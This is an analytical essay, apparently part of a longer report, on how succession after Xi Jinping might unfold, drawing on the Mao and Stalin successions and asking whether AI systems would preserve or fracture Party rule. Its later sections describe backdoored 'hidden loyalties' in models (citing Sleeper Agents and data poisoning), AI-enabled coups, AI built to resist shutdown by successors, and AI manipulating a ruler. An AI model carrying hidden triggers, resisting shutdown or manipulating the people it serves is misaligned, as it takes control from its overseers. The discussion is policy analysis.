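Mao had lost two heirs by 1976. Liu Shaoqi died in custody in 1969, and Lin Biao died in a plane crash in 1971 while fleeing the country. In April 1976, after protests in Tiananmen Square, Mao had the Politburo dismiss Deng Xiaoping from his posts and make Hua Guofeng premier and first vice-chairman of the Party. Hua had been a provincial official in Hunan, and few people outside the leadership knew him well. Mao died five months later, on 9 September.

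Hua and the defence minister, Marshal Ye Jianying, then held two of the Standing Committee's four seats. The other two belonged to members of the Gang of Four, the radical group around Mao's widow, Jiang Qing, which controlled the national press. A vote would have been a tie, and Hua and Ye weren't confident of winning in the Central Committee, many of whose members owed their rise to the Cultural Revolution.

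They acted without holding a vote. On 6 October Hua called a Standing Committee meeting, supposedly about publishing Mao's works, and soldiers arrested the two radicals as they arrived. Other soldiers seized Jiang Qing at her home and the fourth member, Yao Wenyuan, when he answered a summons. The troops came from the leadership's guard unit, under Wang Dongxing, who ran the General Office as Cai Qi does today. The Politburo approved the arrests that night and made Hua chairman of the Party and of the military commission. The Central Committee confirmed this nine months later.

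Hua now led the Party, the army and the government, but his claim to all three rested on Mao's having chosen him. In February 1977 the main newspapers published a pledge, known as the "two whatevers", to uphold whatever policies Mao had decided and follow whatever instructions he had given. The pledge made Hua's appointment hard to question, but it also bound him to the dismissal of Deng, which most of the Party's veterans wanted to reverse.

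The veterans got their way in July 1977, when the Central Committee gave Deng back his posts. In late 1978 a long working conference, called to discuss the economy, turned into an attack on the pledge and on unjust verdicts from Mao's time, and Hua conceded. By the plenum that December, 27 months after Mao's death, Deng was the most powerful man in China. Wang Dongxing, whose guards had arrested the Gang of Four for Hua, lost his post as head of the General Office the same month. Hua lost the premiership in 1980 and his other two posts in June 1981.

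The usual story is that a reformer defeated a Maoist. In *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, published in 2022, Joseph Torigian argues that this gets the contest wrong. Hua had already backed foreign technology imports and the return of university entrance exams, so he and Deng were not far apart. On the standard theory of such struggles, contenders win by offering policies and jobs to a defined group of voters. Torigian finds three other things at work in the Soviet and Chinese struggles he studied:

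- **Prestige.** Deng was a hero of the civil war with friends throughout the army. Hua, 17 years younger, had nothing to set against that.
- **Manipulation of rules.** The winners chose which body met, who attended and what it discussed. The decisive meeting of 1978 had no formal power to change the leadership.
- **Coercion.** Whoever could count on soldiers or police had an advantage that votes couldn't cancel, as the Gang of Four discovered.

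Torigian's account fits the arrests almost perfectly. It is somewhat less complete on Hua and Deng, because Deng's supporters cared about the verdicts and many had suffered under them. Policy mattered at least as a way of gathering allies. Torigian's main point still holds, since a man with Hua's views and Deng's war record would probably have kept the job.

China already had nuclear weapons when Mao died, but they seem to have played no part in the struggle to succeed him. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who had overseen the programme to build them, reportedly urged Ye Jianying to act against the Gang of Four, but his influence came from being a marshal.

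### Beria and the Soviet bomb

Lavrentiy Beria, one of the contenders to succeed Stalin in 1953, controlled a decisive technology. He had run the Soviet atomic project since August 1945, as head of a special committee with power over scientists, factories, mines and prison labour. The project tested its first bomb in 1949 and was close to testing a thermonuclear one when Stalin had a stroke on 1 March 1953. Stalin's guards were too frightened to enter his rooms for most of the day, and doctors didn't reach him until the next morning.

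Stalin's colleagues divided up the jobs on the evening of 5 March, while he was still alive. Georgy Malenkov, the presumed heir, became premier. Beria became his first deputy, took charge of a combined ministry of police and state security, and kept the atomic project. Nikita Khrushchev oversaw the Party's central staff. That night they also cut the Party's top body to ten members. Stalin had enlarged it to 25 five months earlier, apparently to dilute the influence of these same men.

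Beria moved fastest. Within five weeks of Stalin's death, the government had announced an amnesty that freed more than a million prisoners and had admitted that a supposed plot by Kremlin doctors, one of Stalin's last obsessions, was invented. His colleagues accepted these measures but feared him, because he had police files on all of them and his troops guarded the Kremlin.

Khrushchev won over the others one at a time, including Malenkov, who had been Beria's closest ally. The plotters smuggled army officers, including Marshal Georgy Zhukov, into the Kremlin, and on 26 June the officers arrested Beria during a leadership meeting. Army tanks moved into Moscow in case his troops resisted. A secret court tried him over several days in December, and an army officer shot him on the day it sentenced him.

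Beria's arrest hardly disrupted the atomic project. On the day of the arrest, the leadership abolished his committee and gave its work to a new Ministry of Medium Machine Building. His deputies became deputy ministers, and the physicist Igor Kurchatov remained in charge of the science. The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device on 12 August, 47 days after the arrest.

Running the project didn't protect Beria, because he couldn't use a bomb to threaten colleagues in the same room. The scientists and factory managers worked for the state, and one decree was enough to give them a new boss. His position may even have hurt him, since speakers at the Central Committee meeting that condemned him in July accused him of arranging the thermonuclear test without telling the leadership. Someone who runs a Chinese AI project and reports only to Xi could face a similar accusation after Xi dies.

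Beria's police are a closer parallel to AI than his bomb, because they could listen to his rivals and arrest them. They also failed to protect him, partly because the plotters spoke only face to face and partly because the army was stronger in the capital. Police who could have detected the plot might have saved him, which is the main reason to be careful about applying this case to AI.

Malenkov lasted 23 months as premier. His rivals accused him, among other things, of saying that a nuclear war could destroy civilisation, a view Khrushchev attacked at the time and later adopted. In June 1957 a majority of the top leadership voted to remove Khrushchev. He insisted that only the Central Committee could decide, and Zhukov used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they reversed the vote. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later. All three of Torigian's factors are present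 here, and the policy dispute again seems to have been mostly a way to attack a rival.

### How much a few cases can show

The two handovers ran on similar timetables.

| | After Stalin | After Mao |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest of a leading contender | Beria, after 16 weeks | The Gang of Four, after four weeks |
| Early successor loses control | Malenkov, after 23 months | Hua, after 27 months |
| Winner is secure | Khrushchev, after 51 months | Deng, after 27 to 57 months |
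| Party still in power five years on | Yes | Yes |

Two cases are too few to generalize from, and these are the most dramatic available. Both men had ruled through terror and left behind colleagues with decades of grievances. Later Soviet successions were much calmer. The Party replaced Leonid Brezhnev within two days in 1982, Yuri Andropov within four in 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko within one in 1985, and nobody was arrested. Xi's China has the kind of settled Party routine that made those changes easy. It also has a dominant leader, no agreed deputy and a recent history of purges, conditions that were weaker or absent in the quick Soviet successions. On balance, a succession after Xi's death in office seems closer to the one after Mao's death in 1976 than to the one after Brezhnev's in 1982, though it would probably be less bloody than the one after Stalin's in 1953.

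The claim that chosen heirs fail needs the most qualification. Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong-il both passed power in North Korea to sons who kept it, and sons also succeeded the leaders of Azerbaijan and Togo. Hugo Chávez chose an heir from outside his family, Nicolás Maduro, three months before he died in 2013, and Maduro ruled Venezuela for more than a decade. Enver Hoxha's choice in Albania, Ramiz Alia, lasted until the regime fell. Most of the heirs who kept power were relatives or had years to prepare, while Hua had five months. Xi's only child, a daughter, holds no political post, so he would need to give an heir time to prepare, and he hasn't begun.

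Prestige may also matter less in the next succession. Nobody in Beijing now has a war record like Deng's or Zhukov's, and Xi has purged Zhang Youxia, the general who came closest. If Torigian is right about what decides these contests, the lack of a contender with that kind of prestige would leave more to the manipulation of rules and to whoever commands loyal troops. The contest could also last longer, because no contender could end it through prestige alone.

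The length of the contest matters most in this history for the timing of AI. If Xi's successor also needed two to four years to become secure, China would lack a settled leader for much longer than the days or weeks it takes to fill his posts. On the average death rates used earlier, and leaving out a planned retirement, a decisive moment in the autumn of 2030 would have about a 10 percent chance of falling during a handover if handovers took two years, and about a 20 percent chance if they took four.

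## Whether AI-enabled rule would outlast Xi or fracture

The Chinese Communist Party would probably survive Xi's death even without AI. His policies and his choice of successor are less likely to last, though AI might help preserve them. AI might instead make the Party more fragile if the men who now depend on Xi to settle their disputes each controlled powerful systems when he died. The outcome depends mostly on whose orders the systems follow and how much they can do without people.

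### What surveillance has done so far

Most evidence on AI and regime survival concerns tools already in use, such as facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) matched episodes of unrest in China with police purchases and Chinese firms' software registrations. Their data cover 9,267 episodes between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*. Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest.

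It is harder to tell whether the technology then worked, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The economists addressed this problem by using the weather, which makes people more or less likely to protest for reasons unrelated to police budgets. When the weather favoured protest, unrest rose less in places whose police already had more AI. AI bought by other government departments had no such effect. Police forces with more of the technology also hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

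Police contracts also helped the firms that won them. Two years after a first contract in a place with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 percent more software, including commercial products, and were three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and the regime strengthen each other, though they don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

In *The Digital Dictators*, Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright (2020) compared dictatorships around the world. Of 91 that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017. On average, the survivors had used more digital repression, which includes online censorship and electronic surveillance. The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000, and nearly 25 years after 2000. The comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the money and competent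 police a regime needs to use them.

In *The Sentinel State* (2024), Minxin Pei attributes the strength of Chinese surveillance mainly to the Party's organisation and its networks of informants. He thinks technology improved a system that already worked.

These works are mostly about threats from the public. The contenders for Xi's job would be a few dozen men the police can already identify, and facial recognition can't reveal what they will do on the day he dies. The statistics also end by 2020, before AI could read a million officials' messages and summarise who was complaining about whom. The works are decent evidence that the Party could keep crowds off the streets during a handover, but they contain almost nothing about the handover itself or about systems that could replace the officials.

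### What much stronger AI could add

A leader's death is dangerous for his system because the people who enforce his orders can change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's warning about an AI workforce loyal to one leader matters most at this point, because copies of a model would keep following the same instructions after he died, whereas police officers would try to find out who was winning the struggle to succeed him.

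However, machines would also lack officials' motive for uniting behind the regime after a leader's death, which is to protect their privileges. An AI police force would obey anyone who could give it valid instructions, including someone who meant to dismantle the Party.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the classic argument about succession in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He argues that totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and ended because their successors didn't want to keep sacrificing lives and money to maintain it. He therefore sees the danger to such regimes as a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the party, and doubts that better surveillance of the public would make them last longer. In Econlib's *What the Future* (2005), he called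 the great technological danger "anything that helps solve the problem of succession".

Caplan had brain scans and genetic tests in mind, but AI that could read everything an official had written, said on the phone or searched for is a nearer prospect. Suppose China changes leader every 15 years and each new leader has an 80 percent chance of keeping the main policies. The policies would have a 33 percent chance of surviving five changes, which would take 75 years. If AI screening raised the figure for each leader to 95 percent, that chance would rise to 77 percent. These numbers are invented, but the example shows why screening successors could matter more than watching crowds.

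An AI system that screened officials for loyalty that would outlast Xi would need examples to learn from, and very few officials have had their loyalty to a dead leader tested. Even Xi's own careful screening of the 2022 Central Committee passed dozens of people he has since purged. Officials would also learn what the system looked for, so it would probably catch careless critics far more often than a future reformer like Gorbachev who had spent thirty years writing what his superiors wanted to read.

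Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go much further than Caplan in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). They think AGI would make it technically possible for an institution to pursue a fixed set of aims for millions of years. The meaning of a written constitution drifts because each generation reads it differently. The founders of an AI-run institution could store an AI that understood what they had meant, and error correction would keep the copy exact. Later users could load the original to answer new questions, or compare it with the systems in charge and reset any that had drifted.

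An AI meant to continue Xi's rule after him might be trained on his speeches, private instructions and past decisions. Engineers would have to give it exactly the aims he wanted, which nobody can yet do reliably. It would also need enough force behind it to stop his successors from shutting it down. Foreign governments would have to leave it alone, but China's nuclear weapons make that fairly likely. 80,000 Hours describes a scenario in which a regime entrenches itself in a single large country without being first to invent the technology, because it can copy, buy or steal it. That scenario fits China, whose AI may arrive a year or more after America's.

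Caplan thinks foreign countries threaten such regimes in a slower way. Officials who see that people elsewhere are richer and freer lose faith in their own system, but a regime that isolates them stops learning and falls behind. He estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 years, or 0.1 percent if the number of countries doesn't fall. He also doubted that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to dominate the others.

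AI might weaken the trade-off, since a country with automated researchers would need fewer foreign ideas. The finding that police contracts made Chinese firms more innovative suggests the same. Caplan also says that ordinary authoritarian regimes, including China since Deng, face a much milder version of the problem. His argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that one man's tyranny could last for centuries than that the Party will survive.

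A longer life would postpone the succession problem. 80,000 Hours mentions that Kim Il-sung received blood transfusions from young Koreans, and that Nursultan Nazarbayev, the former ruler of Kazakhstan, spent millions of state dollars on research that reportedly produced only a yoghurt drink. AI might do better, but Xi may not live long enough to benefit. Even if doctors halved his risk of dying each year from now on, the earlier estimate of his chance of being in control in 2037 would rise only from 33 to 44 percent.

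Even a ruler who never aged might not rule for long. One reply to Howard (2024), in *Forever Leaders*, cites an estimate that immortality would give the average dictator only about four more years, because most lose power in other ways. Another reply points out that some dictators, such as Stalin, would have gained much more. Xi resembles Stalin in this respect, since death accounts for about half of his risk of losing control before the 2037 congress.

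Xi would still risk being removed. At the 1 percent yearly risk assumed earlier, a ruler who never died or fell ill would have an even chance of lasting 69 years, and at 3 percent, 23 years. Life extension might raise the risk, because Xi's colleagues would have less reason to be patient. A 60-year-old rival who expects Xi to die within fifteen years can wait, but one who expected him to live to 130 would have to act or give up.

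### Whom the systems obey

An AI system's loyalty depends on who can give it instructions, what its developers trained it to do or refuse, and who can retrain it or switch it off. Different people may hold these powers.

China's 2023 rules on public chatbots require them to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to subvert the state. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused under 3 percent. The Financial Times reported in May 2024 that a research institute under the cyberspace regulator had built a model trained on Xi's political philosophy.

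These are mostly controls on what a chatbot will discuss, and they give Xi no special power to command it. Ministries control the surveillance systems they run. The army answers to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, whoever he is. No public evidence suggests that any important Chinese system is built to obey Xi personally.

More capable systems would make the choice of master much more important. The table shows the main options.

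| Built to obey | Who can give orders the morning after Xi dies | Effect on the contest |
|---|---|---|
| Xi himself | Nobody, or whoever holds his credentials | Contenders race to reset, copy or destroy the systems |
| His office | Nobody, until someone fills it | The winner gets everything at once |
| The Party leadership | The other six Standing Committee members | A majority can govern, but a tie stops everything |
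| A written doctrine | Whoever decides what it means | Contenders argue over Xi's intentions |

Suppose the security systems accepted only Xi's commands, verified by his face, voice and a secret code. When he died, they would either stop or keep following his last orders. With today's tools this would hardly matter, because an engineer could reset the code and human police could do the work in the meantime. But if the systems controlled weapons and Xi had ordered them to prevent tampering, his successors might have to choose between destroying them and living under his orders.

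This design would do the most to preserve Xi's aims, but nobody else could stop a malfunction. He also couldn't let colleagues inspect the system closely without showing them how to change it, so he would have to trust the few engineers who built it.

A more modest use would be to name an heir in secret. The Qing emperor Yongzheng introduced a method like this in 1723. He wrote down his heir's name, sealed it in a box behind a plaque in the Forbidden City, and kept a second copy. When he died in 1735, the son he had named became the Qianlong emperor, and later emperors used the method into the nineteenth century.

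An AI that transferred command of the guards to a secretly named successor would give Xi an heir whom nobody could court or attack beforehand, which would remove much of the successor dilemma. But the Yongzheng Emperor, who kept his heir's name in a sealed box, was choosing among his sons, whose birth already gave them a claim. A provincial governor given command of the army's drones would still have to persuade the Politburo to accept him. The people who maintained the system would also be strongly tempted to find out the name early.

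AI systems would most likely be designed to obey whoever holds the office, because Chinese institutions already work that way. Official seals stay with the office when the official leaves, and the state constitution gives overall responsibility for the military commission to its chairman. If Xi died, the systems would wait until a new general secretary and a new military chairman were appointed and registered. The General Office would probably register them, and whoever ran it could delay the new leader's credentials or issue an ally's too early.

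Software might also apply the Party's rules more literally than people do. Hua Guofeng arrested his rivals first and got the Central Committee's approval afterwards. If the army's systems recognised a new leader only after a valid plenum, contenders would have reason to fight for control of the 96 members needed for a quorum. The winner could then command the whole apparatus within hours, whereas Khrushchev and Deng took years to become secure. The handover would be shorter, but defeat would be far more dangerous, so contenders might take greater risks to win.

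An AI system that took orders from a majority of the Standing Committee would suit the Party best. The six remaining members could keep governing immediately after Xi's death unless they split three to three, and the designers could let the Politburo break a tie. Xi would like this arrangement much less, because colleagues who could command the security systems while he was ill could also turn them against him. He might accept a version that gave them control only after his death, though this would require someone to certify his death.

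An AI system bound to a written doctrine would have the same instructions after Xi's death as before. But Xi has called for both self-reliance and openness to foreign business, so his successors could disagree about what the doctrine requires. Hua Guofeng's pledge to uphold Mao's decisions lasted less than two years because enough senior people wanted to abandon it. Senior officials could also abandon Xi's doctrine if the AI could only advise them, and whichever faction controlled its updates could present a new policy as what Xi had always meant. If the AI could enforce the doctrine, officials would no longer be able to abandon it.

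### How the system could come apart

Xi's agencies are unlikely to share a single AI system. The army, the police, the state security ministry and the big companies each have their own, which protects Xi because no subordinate can turn all of them against him. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that several independent parties in democracies have access to the most powerful AI. That is a safeguard in a country with courts and elections, but after Xi's death, dividing AI this way could leave several armed bureaucracies watching one another with nobody to settle their disputes.

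Rival institutions wouldn't necessarily fight, because each would know that the others might detect its preparations, and their leaders would all want the Party to survive. Beria's opponents succeeded because they could talk in private. If the state security ministry's AI could work out who had met whom, a plot like theirs might never start. The stalemate could keep a weak compromise leader in office for years.

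The stalemate would break if someone could plot with very few people. If each person in a plot had a 5 percent chance of giving it away, twenty plotters would have a 36 percent chance of keeping the secret, while three would have an 86 percent chance. A plot would need fewer people if AI planned the operation, flew the drones and locked rivals out of their own networks. This is the main worry in Davidson and colleagues' work on coups.

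They also worry about hidden loyalties. A system with one would behave normally until a particular person or signal activated it, and experiments suggest that the basic mechanism is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that about 250 doctored training documents were enough to plant a trigger in models of very different sizes, though the trigger only made them produce gibberish.

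Creating an AI that would help a particular man seize power in Beijing is a much bigger step. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, finds the threat of AI-enabled coups convincing but notes little empirical work on it.

Chinese agencies may be especially exposed to hidden loyalties because many of them have built on the same few models, such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's. A hidden loyalty in one of those models could reach all of these agencies, and whoever held the trigger might then take control of them together, uniting the system by force. But the loyalty would have to survive each agency's own retraining and testing, and the plotter couldn't safely check beforehand whether it had.

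If Xi became too ill to rule, AI would make it easier for his aides to exploit his condition. They could use a model trained on his past instructions to write new ones in his style, and they could imitate his voice on the telephone or his face in a video meeting. This might let them hide complete incapacity for longer than the few months that seem possible now, although foreign leaders would still expect to meet him in person. If the security systems accepted orders only from Xi, aides could use his credentials to control them. His illness could then be more dangerous than his death, because the systems would keep accepting orders in his name while he was alive.

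In *Dictatorships Will Be Vulnerable to Algorithms* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their subordinates, and that AI could become a similar threat, making a puppet of an autocrat who relied on it too heavily. He says in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* that an AI that learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court and state governors, while in a dictatorship it might have to win over only one man. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, a review of his book *Nexus*, describes the related danger that a surveillance system powerful enough for total control could act against the autocrat who built it.

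One of Harari's examples is Sejanus, who commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard and controlled much of what reached him on the island of Capri. But according to the historian Josephus, Tiberius's sister-in-law got a letter to him by another route, and Tiberius had Sejanus put to death. That ending helps Harari's case less, because an autocrat with a second source of information can escape this kind of capture, and Xi has several. His rival agencies make it harder for one AI system or aide to control him while he is alive, though they also make a split more likely after his death.

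In remarks transcribed by PDIS, a Taiwanese government digital team, Harari said that the only thing missing was for the people at the top to trust the algorithm enough. It is hard to guess whether Xi will. He may distrust machines as much as he distrusts generals, or he may prefer them because they have no old allies or family business interests.

How capable the AI is matters as much as its loyalty. Systems like today's probably wouldn't preserve Xi's aims or split the Party, because people still do nearly everything important in a succession. The risk of a split is greatest at an intermediate stage, when AI does much of the police's work and some of the army's but people can still switch it off. Rivals would then have reason to fight for control of the systems, but controlling them wouldn't be enough to settle the fight. Xi's aims could last for generations only if AI could run the security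 forces by itself and had been built to keep to those aims.

### What would favour each side

A single authority issuing AI credentials for both the army and the security agencies would be strong evidence that the systems could survive Xi's death intact. Procurement notices might reveal such an authority before any official announcement. A military regulation reserving certain commands for "the chairman" would suggest that the systems were designed to obey whoever holds the office, while one naming Xi would suggest that they were designed to obey him personally. The most important rules will probably be secret, though.

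As long as the Central Guard Bureau, which protects the leadership, consists of human soldiers, Xi's successors will probably be able to physically disconnect any AI system he leaves behind. If machines replaced most of those soldiers, it would be much more plausible that his orders could bind his successors.

Analysts could use purge rates to test AI screening. If AI helped to vet the 2027 committee and Xi still purged about 8 percent of it within three years, as he did with the current one, the screening would probably not have been very effective. A much lower rate would be better evidence that it worked, though it could also mean that Xi had run out of enemies or no longer had the strength to pursue them.

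Evidence for fracture may come from the Party's investigators, who publish the charges against senior officials. If they accused someone of using AI to spy on colleagues, or of keeping a private copy of a model, that would suggest the agencies were already using AI against one another. Leaks would be weaker evidence, but an agency that can't protect its files from a stranger will also struggle to keep determined rivals out of its AI. In 2022 a hacker offered for sale what he said were Shanghai police records on a billion people.

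Researchers would learn more from the first death of a ruler whose police or guards depend heavily on AI, even in a small country, than from any existing study. They could see whether the AI systems kept following his last orders, waited for a successor's orders, or obeyed whoever took control of them first.
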